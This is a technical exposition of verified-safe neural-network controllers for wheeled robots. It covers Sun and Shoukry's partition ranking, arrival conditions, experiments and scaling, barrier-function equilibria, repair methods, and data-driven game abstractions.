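For a cell q and a safe partition P, Sun and Shoukry define a progress set Q(q, P). A cell q′ is in this set if an edge labelled P leads from q to q′ and some route from q through q′ reaches the goal within T steps, with Dist falling at every step. An edge can lower Dist by at most 1, because otherwise q would have a route to the goal shorter than its shortest. So if Dist(q) is at most T, the progress set contains every cell q′ that an edge labelled P reaches from q and for which Dist(q′) = Dist(q) − 1, and no others. If Dist(q) is more than T, the set is empty.

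The states in q that can make progress under P form the region

I(q, P) = the union of q ∩ Pre(q′, P) over all q′ in Q(q, P).

Sun and Shoukry assign to q the safe partition P for which I(q, P) has the largest volume (length, on a line). In the line example, I(q₂, P₁) has length 1 and I(q₂, P₂) has length 0.5, so q₂ gets P₁. q₁ has the same two lengths, so it also gets P₁.

This ranking is optimistic, because Pre lets each state choose its own formula from P. Suppose the system is x′ = 2x + u and the interval [0, 1) is both the cell and the target, since the example concerns only Pre. The partition contains the constant inputs between −1 and 0. States below 0.5 reach the target with u = 0, and states from 0.5 up reach it with u = −1, so Pre covers the whole cell and the partition gets the highest possible score, 1. But any single u works for only half of the cell, because doubling stretches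 the cell to twice the length of the target. A ReLU network in this partition cannot switch inputs partway through the cell, because K is zero on every linear region and the network is continuous, which makes its output constant.

A partition containing only the formula u = −0.75x would give x′ = 1.25x, which stays below 1 for every x below 0.8. This partition would score 0.8 and come second, although its formula works for more of the cell than any network in the winning partition.

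Dist is also optimistic, because a short route that only a few states can take sets the value for the whole cell. Suppose the line example had a third partition P₃, with b between −1.2 and −1. P₃ is safe at q₂ because it leads from there to [0.8, 2), so every state moves to q₁ or the goal. But the states below 2.2 can now reach the goal in one step, so Dist(q₂) drops to 1. Dist(q₁) is also 1, so moving from q₂ to q₁ no longer counts as progress. The scores at q₂ become 0.2 for P₃ and zero for P₁, even though every controller in P₁ still takes the state from q₂ to q₁ within two steps. A false edge from q₂ to the goal would distort the ranking in the same way.

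Sun and Shoukry treat the ranking as a heuristic and suggest trying the next partition if the best-ranked one fails. A stricter rule would accept a partition only if every formula in it sent every state in q to a cell closer to the goal. The weight projection would then guarantee arrival just as it guarantees safety. But in the line example, P₁ fails this test because b = −0.6 leaves some states in q₂. Dividing P₁ into narrower partitions would not help. Only b = −1 sends the whole of q₂ to q₁, so the strict rule would leave no partition of nonzero width to train in.

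### Computing a predecessor set

Sun and Shoukry propose to compute Pre with the polyhedral methods of Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*. These methods apply to systems whose next state is Ax + Bu + c, with different A, B and c in different polytopes. Yordanov and colleagues use them to find the inputs that can take some state in one polytope into another. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) describes the corresponding calculation for states. Without the constant and the disturbance, it has two steps:

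1. Subtract Bu from t, for every corner u of the input set and every corner t of the target. The convex hull of the results contains every value of Ax from which some input leads to the target.
2. Write this hull as a list of linear inequalities, Hy ≤ k, and put Ax in place of y. The predecessor set contains the states x with HAx ≤ k.

In the line example, A and B are both 1. The corners of q₁ are 1 and 2, and the corners of P₁ are −1 and −0.6. Subtracting each corner of P₁ from each corner of q₁ gives 2, 1.6, 3 and 2.6. Their hull runs from 1.6 to 3, so Pre(q₁, P₁) covers all of q₂.

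*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) finds such a set by solving Ax + Bu = t for x at each pair of corners, which requires every equation to have a unique solution. The inequalities don't require this. The problem is even simpler when a single fixed formula, Cx + d, gives the next state. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) proves that the states that then reach the target Hy ≤ k are those with HCx ≤ k − Hd.

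A controller partition is harder to handle than a set of inputs because both K and x can vary in u = Kx + b, and their product is not linear. The calculation stays simple if the partition is a box and no coordinate of the state changes sign within the cell. The smallest and largest inputs available at x are then affine functions of x, so the pairs (x, u) that are allowed and lead to the target form a polytope. Eliminating u from the polytope's inequalities gives the part of Pre that lies in the cell.

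The robot's sines and cosines rule out an exact polytope. An engineer can instead divide the cell into thin slices by heading. At a given heading, every position shifts by the same amount in a step, so the positions that land in q′ form a rectangle, and adding up the slices gives an approximate volume. (The 25% above is the result of this calculation, with an integral in place of the slices.)

An approximate Pre is good enough for the ranking. The ranking compares only safe partitions, so a wrong order cannot cause a collision. It also cannot lead to a false proof of arrival, because the proof depends on where the trained networks send the robot. An error in Pre can waste training on a poor partition or, if a false edge lowers Dist for some cell, set a condition for arrival that no network can meet.

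### What training has to supply

The chosen partition, P\*, limits the formulas that a cell's network may use, and training selects among them. Sun and Shoukry allow either imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an expert supplies pairs of a state x and the input u to apply there, and every pair must satisfy u = Kx + b for some (K, b) in P\*. In reinforcement learning, inputs that satisfy the same condition earn a high reward. Both methods favour formulas in P\* during training, and the weight projection then puts the network's formulas inside it.

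A good choice of partition can limit the damage from a badly chosen reward. Suppose the reward in the line example penalises effort, measured by the size of b. In P₂, the network scores best with b = 0, so the state never moves. In P₁, it scores best with b = −0.6, and the state still reaches the goal from anywhere in q₂ within four steps.

The condition applies to each example separately, so an expert's examples may all satisfy it even if no single network in P\* can reproduce them. In the system x′ = 2x + u, an expert could choose u = 0 when x < 0.5 and u = −1 when x ≥ 0.5. Every example uses an input from the partition, but the network must be constant over the cell. If the examples are spread evenly over the cell, minimising the squared error gives u = −0.5, which sends states between 0.25 and 0.75 to the target and the rest outside it.

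More examples of the same kind would not change this result. The designer could split the cell at 0.5 and give each half its own network and constant. A partition with nonzero K would also work, because u = −x keeps every state where it is, inside the target.

### When arrival is certain

Theorem 10 of Sun and Shoukry gives a condition for arrival that the designer can check after training. For each surviving cell q, let Reach(q) be the set of states the robot can reach in one step from q under the cell's trained network. If Reach(q) lies inside the cells of the progress set Q(q, P\*) for every surviving cell q, the robot reaches the goal within T steps from any of these cells.

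To prove this, suppose the robot starts in a cell q with Dist(q) = d. The progress set of q must contain the robot's next cell, so it cannot be empty, and d is therefore at most T. After one step, the robot is in a cell whose Dist is d − 1. If that cell is not the goal, the condition applies to it too, and the next step lowers Dist to d − 2. After d steps Dist is zero, so the robot is in the goal cell, the only cell with that value. Dist falls at every step, like the stage number in the earlier controller built by repeating the controllable predecessor, but Dist is assigned to a whole cell.

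The proof requires only that Dist be a whole number that falls at every step and reaches zero only at the goal. Any other numbering of the cells with these properties would also work, as long as no starting cell has a number above T. With P₃ available, Dist gives q₂ the value 1, and the condition fails at q₂. If the designer gives q₂ the value 2 instead, the network with b = −1 passes.

As stated, the theorem covers every surviving cell, so its condition fails if even one is more than T steps from the goal. The designer can apply the same proof to only the cells with Dist at most T. A robot that starts in one of these cells moves only to cells with lower Dist, so it never enters an excluded cell.

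The proof also assumes that exactly one network acts at each state. In the combined controller of Sun and Shoukry, each cell has a small logic unit that outputs 1 if the state satisfies all the cell's inequalities and 0 otherwise. The controller multiplies each network's output by the number from its cell's unit and adds the products. On a border shared by two cells, both units would output 1 and the robot would receive the sum of two steering commands, which neither cell's analysis covers. Assigning each border to only one cell, as in the line example, prevents this.

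Checking the condition is easier than verifying the whole controller over T steps, since each check involves one cell, one small network and one step. As in other forward analysis, an outer approximation of Reach(q) is sufficient. When a cell fails the check, Sun and Shoukry retrain only that cell's network, for example with more data from the cell. If that fails, they move to the next partition in the ranking. Neither change affects the checks on other cells, because Dist depends on the graph, not the networks.

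*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also makes repairs local. It works with learned controllers whose output is constant on each cell and which can be written exactly as logic circuits. It corrects unsafe behaviour with an exact patch to the part of the circuit responsible.

Without the check, Sun and Shoukry's method guarantees safety but not that the robot will reach its goal. They say in their overview that liveness needs an extra step of formal verification. In their conclusion, however, they say that the method makes verification after training unnecessary, which is true only for safety.

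### Cells that take several steps to leave

The condition in Theorem 10 is sufficient for arrival but not necessary. In the line example, suppose the networks of q₁ and q₂ both use b = −0.6. Reach(q₂) is [1.4, 2.4), which is not inside q₁, so the condition fails. But the state still reaches the goal, because it moves 0.6 closer at every step and cannot jump over it. From 2.9, for example, it moves to 2.3, 1.7, 1.1 and then 0.5, which is in the goal. If T is at least 4, this controller meets the specification from every state in q₂.

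For the wheeled robot, the condition may be impossible to meet. If the robot's step is shorter than the sides of a rectangle of the floor, a robot that starts at the back of the rectangle is still inside it after one step. By turning, it may enter a cell that covers the same rectangle with a different heading and a lower Dist. But there are only finitely many such cells, and from some states in the one with the lowest Dist, the robot cannot leave the rectangle in one step. So with steps of 0.4 metres and cells half a metre wide, every network fails the check somewhere on any route to the goal. The designer could use smaller cells, a longer time step, or a condition that allows the robot several steps in a cell.

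Yordanov and colleagues developed such a condition for controllers that apply a fixed set of inputs in each cell. They call a set of inputs stuttering if the system may still be in the same cell after one step but cannot stay there forever. For an affine system whose cell is a polytope, the possible one-step displacements from that cell form another polytope. If this second polytope does not contain zero, every step moves the state at least a fixed distance in one direction, so the state must eventually leave the cell.

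In the line example, the displacements under P₁ lie between −1 and −0.6, while those under P₂ include zero. Under P₁, the robot therefore cannot follow the edge from q₂ back to itself forever, and the only other edge leads to q₁. The same holds at q₁, where the only other edge leads to the goal. Once the analysis rules out endless self-loops, projecting both networks into P₁ guarantees arrival as well as safety, whichever b training selects. The guarantee allows up to two steps in each cell, so it holds only if the deadline is at least four steps.

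*Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) studies a more general way to record such facts. It adds "persistent live groups" to the abstract graph so that a planner does not treat staying in a cell forever as possible when the real system would have to leave.

Peper and colleagues measured how much these loops matter for a wheeled robot with the same equations of motion and a fixed controller. With polytope approximations, their software verified only 19.5% of the cells from which the robot reaches its goal safely. About 0.5% of the cells had an edge back to themselves. They removed these edges where they could prove that the robot leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps, and the share of verified cells rose to 40.1%. With looser bounding boxes, the share rose only from 19.2% to 19.6%, perhaps because many false edges between different cells remained.

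Peper and colleagues also tried splitting cells, a standard way to remove false edges, without first removing the loops. They started from a coarser grid of 8,000 cells and refined it to about 15,000. The share of verified cells stayed at about 9% with polytopes and fell from 9.4% to 4.5% with bounding boxes. They attribute the poor result to the many loops that splitting left in place.

### Enforcing progress during the run, or estimating its probability

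Sun and Shoukry say that projecting the weights cannot enforce liveness. A monitor that acts while the controller runs can also use the history of what the system has done so far. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds such a monitor, called a shield, to policies that have already been trained. The shield uses a known graph of the system's moves to identify where progress is necessary, and uses the history to check whether the policy has made enough progress. For the wheeled robot, this would require edges that the robot is guaranteed to be able to follow, which neither the posterior graph nor the predecessor graph provides.

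In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry use a robot model that includes a random error, and they replace the volume ranking with a probability. For each cell and partition, they take the state at the centre of the cell and the formula at the centre of the partition, and compute the probability that the next state falls in each other cell. They then work backward from the deadline, choosing at each step the partition with the highest probability of completing the task.

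A real robot is rarely at the centre of a cell, and its network rarely uses the central formula, so its true probability of success can differ from the computed one. Sun and Shoukry prove that the difference is at most HZΔ. H is the number of steps, Z is the number of states in a small automaton that tracks progress on the task, and Δ is an error per step that shrinks in proportion to the widths of the cells and partitions. With 20 steps and a three-state automaton, Δ must be at most 1/600 to guarantee an error of no more than 10 percentage points.

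Δ also depends on how sharply the distribution of the next state changes when the current state or input changes slightly. Weaker noise makes this change sharper and Δ larger, so a more predictable robot needs a finer grid. For a robot with no noise, like the one in the 2021 paper, the bound gives no information, and the designer still has to check where each network sends its cell.

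## The robot results, and whether guaranteed safety gets in the way of arriving

Sun and Shoukry tested their 2021 method on two simulated floors with obstacles and then on a small robotic car. The simulations used the wheeled robot's equations with a time step of 0.1. The cells were all the same size on the first floor but varied in size on the second. Both simulations used eight heading intervals and 160 controller partitions.

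| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 552 | 904 |
| Safe and reachable cells | 400 | 632 |
| Computing the reachable sets | 52.6 s | 88.1 s |
| Building the posterior graph | 82.3 s | 159.1 s |
| Finding the safe partitions | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |
| Choosing a partition for each cell | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| Collecting training data | 367 s | 601 s |
| Training and projecting the networks | 463 s | 695 s |

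The whole process took about 16 minutes for the first floor and 26 minutes for the second on a single processor core. "Reachable" presumably means the predecessor graph contains a route from the cell to the goal.

The training data came from a model-predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Each safe cell had its own network with one hidden layer of four neurons. With three inputs, four neurons can produce at most 15 linear regions, so the weight projection has few regions to list. Sun and Shoukry projected each network once, after training, instead of alternating between the two. Training and projection together took just over a second per network.

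They then plotted paths from starting states close to the obstacles or facing them. Every plotted path avoided the obstacles and reached the goal.

### Ordinary imitation learning and the robotic car

For comparison, Sun and Shoukry used the same data to train single networks for the whole floor by ordinary imitation learning, which only tries to copy the expert. These networks had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, two of 64, or three of 128. For each network, Sun and Shoukry found a starting state from which the robot hit an obstacle. Their own controllers avoided the obstacles from the same states.

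Size does not explain the difference. A network with three inputs and four hidden neurons has 21 weights and constants, so the combined controller has about 8,400 on the first floor and 13,300 on the second. The largest ordinary network has 33,665.

One collision shows that a network is unsafe, but not how often it fails. Sun and Shoukry also compare the controllers only on collisions, and do not report how often either kind reached the goal.

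The robotic car, PiCar, ran its networks on a small onboard computer, while a motion-capture system measured its position and heading. Sun and Shoukry modelled the car as a bicycle with a driven rear wheel and added a bounded disturbance to cover errors in the model. They trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The car drove several loops of a race track without a collision, which they report as a success for safety only.

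### The evidence on arrival

The evidence that the 2021 controllers reach the goal is a set of plotted simulations. Each plot covers one starting state, but the liveness condition has to hold for every state in the safe cells. Theorem 10 could have covered them all, but the experiments section reports neither a check of the theorem's condition nor a value for the deadline T.

The controllers would probably have failed the check. Each area of the first floor has eight cells, one per heading, so the floor's 552 cells cover only 69 areas. A robot moving in steps of 0.1 would almost certainly need several steps to cross an area, which would make the condition impossible to meet everywhere on a route. The robot could still reach its goal, because the condition is sufficient for arrival but not necessary.

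Sun and Shoukry nevertheless write that their safety guarantee "does not impede training" for liveness with standard learning techniques. The plots support only the weaker claim that, on these two floors, training found controllers that were safe everywhere and reached the goal from the states shown. A direct test would count the starting states from which the robot reaches the goal, with and without the safety limits. The paper doesn't include this count.

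### How the computing time grows

Finer cells and partitions would make the safety limits less restrictive, so the computing time they require matters for arrival too. Sun and Shoukry say that this time grows linearly with the number of cells and the number of partitions. Their measurements agree for the reachable sets, but not for the posterior graph. When they doubled the number of cells, the time to build the graph roughly quadrupled, from 82.3 to 333.0 seconds on the first floor and from 159.1 to 634.6 seconds on the second. Software that compares every reachable set with every cell would show this growth. On a uniform grid, the software could instead work out the overlapping cells from the corners of the reachable box.

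At these rates, if all the widths on the first floor were halved, computing the reachable sets would take 128 times as long, or almost two hours. Building the graph would take 1,024 times as long, or about 23 hours, because its time grows with the square of the number of cells.

Sun and Shoukry also measured how the time grows with the number of state variables. They used a simple linear system with two inputs and kept the number of partitions fixed.

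| State variables | Cells | Reachable sets | Posterior graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521.0 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258.1 s | 9,840.4 s |

They conclude that the method handles a high-dimensional system in reasonable time. With ten variables, the graph took about two and three-quarter hours to compute. But each added variable only doubles the number of cells, so each new variable has just two intervals. With eight intervals per variable, as for the robot's heading, the ten-variable system would need more than a billion cells.

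This test measures computing time, not control performance. The system follows x′ = x + Bu with a two-dimensional input u, so its state can move only within a plane through its starting point. In ten dimensions, most starting states therefore cannot reach a small goal under any controller.

### Routes that the safety analysis closes

Removing unsafe cells and partitions can remove every route to the goal, even if a safe route exists. Suppose the robot has to drive through a corridor one cell wide. Every heading interval includes some headings that are not parallel to the walls. A robot that has one of these headings and is close enough to the wall it is drifting toward will hit that wall in the next step, however it steers.

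One such state makes the cell unsafe under every partition. The whole corridor therefore joins the unsafe set U, even though a robot in the middle could drive straight through. Narrower heading intervals do not help, because each still includes headings that point slightly toward a wall. Narrower floor cells can help, because the corridor is then several cells wide and the robot has room to turn back before it reaches the outermost cells.

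Over-approximation can rule out a route even when no state in the cell is in danger. In the earlier cell, both position coordinates are between 1 and 1.5 metres, headings are between 0.5 and 1 radian, and each step is 0.4 metres. The computed box extends beyond 1.8 metres in both coordinates, so it would overlap a pillar occupying positions where both coordinates exceed 1.8. This happens under every partition, so the analysis would discard the cell. But the robot could hit the pillar in one step only if the sine and cosine of its heading both exceeded 0.75, which is impossible. Dividing the heading interval at 0.75 radians gives two boxes that both miss the pillar.

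When Sun and Shoukry doubled the number of grid cells, the share of the floor that was safe and reachable stayed at 72% on the first test floor and 70% on the second. Raising the number of partitions from 160 to 640 did not change the number of safe and reachable cells either. Perhaps the original grids had left little for finer ones to recover. If so, these floors are a poor test of narrow passages, where the method is most likely to lose a route.

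### When projection slows a good policy

Even if a route remains, the weight projection can make a network miss a deadline it would otherwise have met. In the earlier example on a line, the state follows x′ = x + b and the goal is [0, 1). Suppose the network has learned b = −1, but the chosen partition allows only values between −0.5 and 0. The projection changes b to −0.5. Starting from 2.9, the original network reaches the goal in two steps, but the projected one needs four, so it misses a deadline of three.

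Sun and Shoukry reduce this risk by training each network on data that already agree with its partition. They report that the projection usually made only small changes to the weights and that the networks performed well after a single projection. They give no figures for the size of the changes or for performance before and after projection.

### A safety constraint that stops the robot short

Safety constraints can also create a new point where the system comes to rest. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) proved this for a widely used type of controller. It combines a control barrier function h, which keeps the state out of the obstacle, with a control Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the state is from the goal. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and the controller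 is designed to reduce V.

At each moment the controller solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

minimise |u|² + pw²

subject to dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + w and dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here p is a positive weight, and γ and α are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The slack variable w lets the controller miss the required rate of progress toward the goal, with a penalty. The safety constraint has no slack, so the controller gives up progress when safety and progress conflict.

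In their example, the controller sets the velocity of a point on a plane, and the goal is the origin. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), and

V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²).

At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), V is about 10.1 and falls fastest straight down, into the disc. To go around, a point there would have to slide along the edge, and V would rise to about 12.2 before falling. The controller doesn't let V rise, even temporarily, so the point stays where it is. Points that start nearby end up there too, and Reis and colleagues show that even one starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reaches the origin.

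The trap depends on how V curves. For this system, a resting point can occur on the edge where V and h increase fastest in the same direction. It is stable if V curves upward along the edge strongly enough to outweigh the obstacle's curvature. In the example, V weights sideways displacement six times as heavily as vertical displacement. If it weighted both equally, V would be highest on the edge at the top of the disc, and the slightest sideways push would send the moving point around the disc.

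Reis and colleagues remove the trap by letting the controller rotate V around the goal. An extra constraint keeps V and h from lining up near the obstacle. They prove that the new controller stays safe and has no resting points on the obstacle's edge if h is convex and the input matrix has full rank. In their simulations, every path that had been stuck reached the goal.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) later proposed another modified quadratic program for the same problem. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) cites research on safety filters, which correct a controller's input while it runs. That research covers unbounded paths and limit cycles as well as resting points, so a system with a safety filter can keep moving forever without arriving.

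For the wheeled robot, which cannot stop, the equivalent failure is to circle forever through safe cells.

Sun and Shoukry's method gives some protection against such traps. In the disc example, V does not account for the obstacle. Dist, the number of edges on the shortest route to the goal, accounts for obstacles because the predecessor graph contains only safe moves. Every cell with a route to the goal has an edge to a cell with a lower Dist, so its available moves cannot all lead farther away. But an edge does not guarantee a move, so the robot can still end up in a loop. No loop can pass the check in Theorem 10, because Dist cannot fall at every step and return to its starting value.

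### Repairing a controller that does not arrive

If the robot doesn't arrive, the designer can retrain the failing cell's network or move to the next-ranked partition. Retraining takes about a second at the speed of the 2021 experiments, plus the time to collect more data. If no partition works, or the graph has no route, the designer has to change the grid.

Sun and Shoukry's 2024 article on temporal-logic tasks automates this last response. The algorithm halves the widths of the cells and partitions until the computed probability of success reaches a chosen threshold from every starting cell. It then fine-tunes existing networks for the new cells rather than training from scratch. The loop has no other stopping rule, so it never ends if no controller can reach the threshold.

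Retraining one network can be enough because the check in Theorem 10 applies to each cell separately. In many other designs, the cause of a failure may lie several steps earlier. For example, a car about to hit a wall may already be moving too fast to stop, so changing its last action would not prevent the crash.

The repair procedure in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* deals with this problem for controllers that apply one fixed action in each cell. It works as follows:

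1. Compute the sets of states that the system can reach at each step, until one of them threatens to become unsafe.
2. Search for other actions that would keep that set safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search for actions that stay safe for one step longer.
4. Combine the changes needed for all the failures, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell.
5. Apply the changes and resume the forward calculation at the earliest step they affect.

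The article proves that this procedure always ends, and that an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists within the approximation used. Retraining has no such guarantee because gradient descent may fail on every partition in the list.

Before training begins, Sun and Shoukry find the states from which a collision is inevitable, so they do not need to search backward through earlier steps after a failure. This requires analysing every cell under every partition, including many that the final controller never uses. The 2026 procedure analyses only what its controller can reach, and looks for alternatives only where it fails.

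However, the 2026 procedure repairs only safety failures. It treats a path as safe once it has entered the goal, but does not require any path to enter it. A car that safely circles forever would need no repair, and a patch that prevents a collision could replace the action that led to the goal. To repair failures to arrive in the same way, the search would have to require progress as well as safety, for example by requiring a number such as Dist to fall at every step.

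### From safe paths to a probability of arriving

Sun and Shoukry's group first extended the method to tasks that are unknown during training. In *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues (2021) trained a set of networks in advance, then selected and combined some of them once the task was known. They tested this on a wheeled robot in cluttered environments that were not in the training data. Sun and Shoukry later wrote that this work aimed only for collision-free paths.

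Their 2024 article brought the goal back, but handled it differently. The 2021 method discards every unsafe partition before searching for a route. The 2024 method treats reaching the goal and avoiding the obstacles as one task, and its planner maximises the probability of completing that task.

This changes which routes the robot may take. Suppose a short route past an obstacle succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in a collision. A longer route never causes a collision but reaches the goal by the deadline with probability only 0.8. The 2024 planner takes the short route, which the 2021 method would have ruled out because of the collision risk. The robot therefore loses its absolute guarantee against collisions.

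The 2024 article also contains a theorem that bears on whether the restrictions get in the way. Sun and Shoukry compare their combined networks with the best possible controller of any kind. They prove that the two probabilities of completing the task differ by at most

HZ(Δ + Δ\*).

As in the earlier bound, H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states and Δ is the error per step. Δ\* is a similar error for the best controller, and it too shrinks in proportion to the widths of the cells and partitions. So on a fine enough grid, confining each network to a partition barely lowers the probability of success. This is the closest the group comes to proving that its restrictions do not hinder the robot in reaching its goal, but the theorem applies only to robots with random errors in their motion, and the question remains open for robots without noise.

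The experiments in the 2024 article also provide more evidence that the robot reaches its goal. In simulation, Sun and Shoukry trained 658 small networks on one floor in about 40 minutes, then gave the robot five new floors. If the plan required a network that did not exist yet, they copied the most similar one and fine-tuned it for 80 episodes instead of the usual 800. On one new floor, the robot's path took 35 steps and required 28 new networks, which took 10.5 seconds to train. The plotted paths on all six floors avoided the obstacles and reached the goal.

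They also tested PiCar on tasks with a goal, which the 2021 experiments had not reported. They trained on four layouts and tested on one of these and three new ones. In the new layouts, the car had to take a route past the obstacles that could not be produced by gradually bending any of the training routes. It completed all four tasks. They compared their method with PEARL, which learns from several tasks how to adapt quickly to another. PEARL's controller was safe in the familiar layout, but not in the three new ones, even after collecting 100 trajectories in each. As in 2021, they reported individual paths rather than success rates over many starting states.

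The 2024 planner also handles more cells in less time. For a ten-variable system with 59,049 cells, it built its model in about 26 minutes and chose the partitions in another seven. It saved some of that time by considering only 25 partitions in each cell, those closest to what a network trained on expert examples would do. This shortcut reintroduces a form of the earlier risk, because the partition that leads to the goal may not be among the 25. To account for this, the adaptive algorithm doubles the number of partitions it considers each time it refines the grid.

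The group also used neural networks to guide the search for a controller built on a finite abstraction. *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (Sun, 2022) describes this method, called NNSynth. NNSynth trains a network on expert data, takes the network's action at a representative point of each cell, and adds nearby actions as alternatives. It then searches these actions for a controller that meets the specification. If the search fails, it converts the best controller so far back into a network, trains it further, and repeats the process.

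*NNSynth* (2021) tests whether these repeated corrections help or hinder learning. One version trained for five rounds of 50 epochs, with a correction after each round, and the other trained for 250 epochs without interruption. With the corrections, the probability of meeting the specification improved from round to round, and the paper concludes that converting the corrected controller back into a network helped training overall. The 2021 robot experiments could not have shown this benefit because they projected each network only once, after training.

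## Bounding the next step from both sides when the model is learned from data

An edge in Sun and Shoukry's graphs means only that some state in one cell may be able to move to another, and drawing it requires the robot's equations. In *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025) use recorded data instead of equations to compute two sets of next cells. The outer set contains every cell that the system may enter in one step. The inner set contains only cells that it can enter, with some probability, from every state in the starting cell.

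### What a sample shows about nearby states

The system follows x′ = f(x, u) + w, where f is unknown and w is random noise. The designer can put the system in a state, apply an input and record the next state. The designer must also know in advance a Lipschitz constant L for f and a box [l, h] that contains the noise. The constant means that the values of f at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. The designer does not need to know how the noise is distributed within the box.

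Suppose a sample starts at xᵢ and lands at xᵢ⁺. The noise was between l and h, so f(xᵢ, u) lies between xᵢ⁺ − h and xᵢ⁺ − l. For another state x, both limits move outward by L‖xᵢ − x‖. Combining all the samples that used the input u gives

lower bound on f(x, u) = (largest value of xᵢ⁺ − L‖xᵢ − x‖) − h

upper bound on f(x, u) = (smallest value of xᵢ⁺ + L‖xᵢ − x‖) − l

Suppose an input moves one coordinate of a robot by 1 unit, with noise of up to 1.5 in either direction and L = 1. A sample that starts at 0 and lands at 2 means f(0) is between 0.5 and 3.5. A second sample that starts at 0.2 and lands at 0 means f(0) is between −1.7 and 1.7. Together, the samples limit f(0) to between 0.5 and 1.7, a range that contains the true value, 1. Samples whose noise pushed in opposite directions narrow the range most.

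If L is too small, the bounds may exclude the true next state. A lower bound computed from the data that exceeds an upper bound shows that L is too small, but no amount of data can prove that L is large enough. A cautious designer will choose a large L and accept looser bounds. Other methods first fit the dynamics with Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function along with its uncertainty. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one of these methods that still relies on Lipschitz bounds.

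Peper and colleagues use sampling without such a constant. They draw random states and record the moves until a statistical test shows, with 99% confidence, that less than 1% of states make a move missing from the graph. For their wheeled robot, this took about 19 million samples on a grid of 216,000 cells. The missing moves could still be spread over thousands of cells, and some could be dangerous.

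### The two successor sets

For a cell s and an input u, Sağlam and colleagues compute two intervals for each coordinate, taking the highest and lowest bounds over all the states in s:

- The outer interval runs from (lowest lower bound) + l to (highest upper bound) + h. The outer set contains every cell that overlaps it.
- The inner interval runs from (highest upper bound) + l to (lowest lower bound) + h. The inner set contains every cell that lies wholly inside it.

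From a state x, the noise can carry the system anywhere between f(x, u) + l and f(x, u) + h. The inner interval lies within this range for every x in s. So if the noise has no gaps within its box, the system has a positive probability of entering each inner cell from every state in s.

In the example, suppose the cells are 1 unit wide and s is [0, 1). With perfect data, f ranges from 1 to 2 over the cell. The outer interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 and overlaps five cells, while the inner interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and contains only [1, 2). If poor data leave f uncertain by 2 units each way, the outer interval overlaps nine cells and the inner interval is empty, because its lower end (2.5) would be above its upper end (0.5). In two dimensions, good data give an outer set of 5 × 5 cells and an inner set of one cell. Poor data give an outer set of 9 × 9 cells and an empty inner set. Sağlam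 and colleagues use the same sizes in their experiments.

The inner set can contain a cell only if the range of the noise is at least the spread of f over s plus the width of a cell, so noise must act on every coordinate. Sun and Shoukry's simulated robot has no noise, so its inner sets would all be empty. Overstating the noise enlarges the outer set but does not enlarge the inner set, because l and h cancel out of the inner interval once the bounds are written in full.

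*An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) approximated a system from both sides with two separate finite models. The newer method puts both sets into one graph and treats control as a game on that graph.

### A game between the controller, an adversary and chance

The game comes from Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games*. Each round has three moves:

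1. The controller sees the current cell and picks an input.
2. An adversary draws up a list of possible next cells. The list must include the whole inner set, and the adversary may add one other cell from the outer set.
3. Chance picks the next cell from the list.

The adversary represents the designer's uncertainty about where the state is within the cell and, with a learned model, about the values of f between the samples. The noise is left to chance, whereas in the usual worst-case game the adversary controls it too. Wherever the inner set is empty, the problem reduces to that worst-case game, because the adversary's list then contains a single cell, which the adversary chooses.

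Majumdar and colleagues use two small systems, each with a left cell and a right cell, to show why the outer set alone is not enough. In the first, every state in the left cell may move right at the next step. In the second, some may move right while others stay in the left cell forever. The left cell has the same outer set in both systems, but its inner set contains the right cell only in the first. If the goal is in the right cell, the controller can reach it from every state in the left cell only in the first system.

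To stay safe, the controller must choose inputs whose outer sets contain no cell from which it could lose, because the adversary can put any outer cell on the list.

To measure progress toward the goal, Majumdar and colleagues give each winning cell a rank, with rank 0 for the goal. The controller's chosen input must lead to at least one inner cell of lower rank or, if the inner set is empty, only to outer cells of lower rank. The rank may therefore rise at some steps, as long as every state has some chance of moving to a lower rank, whereas Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 10 requires Dist to fall at every step from every state in the cell.

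Let R be the highest rank, and suppose each step lowers the rank with probability at least ε > 0. From any winning cell, the probability of reaching the goal within R steps is then at least εᴿ. The probability of not having arrived after k periods of R steps is at most (1 − εᴿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

### Fairness and the missing deadline

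The software that solves the game does not use a value of ε. It assumes fairness, which means that if play returns to the same list infinitely often, every cell on the list must come up infinitely often. The adversary therefore cannot win by choosing the same unhelpful outcome forever.

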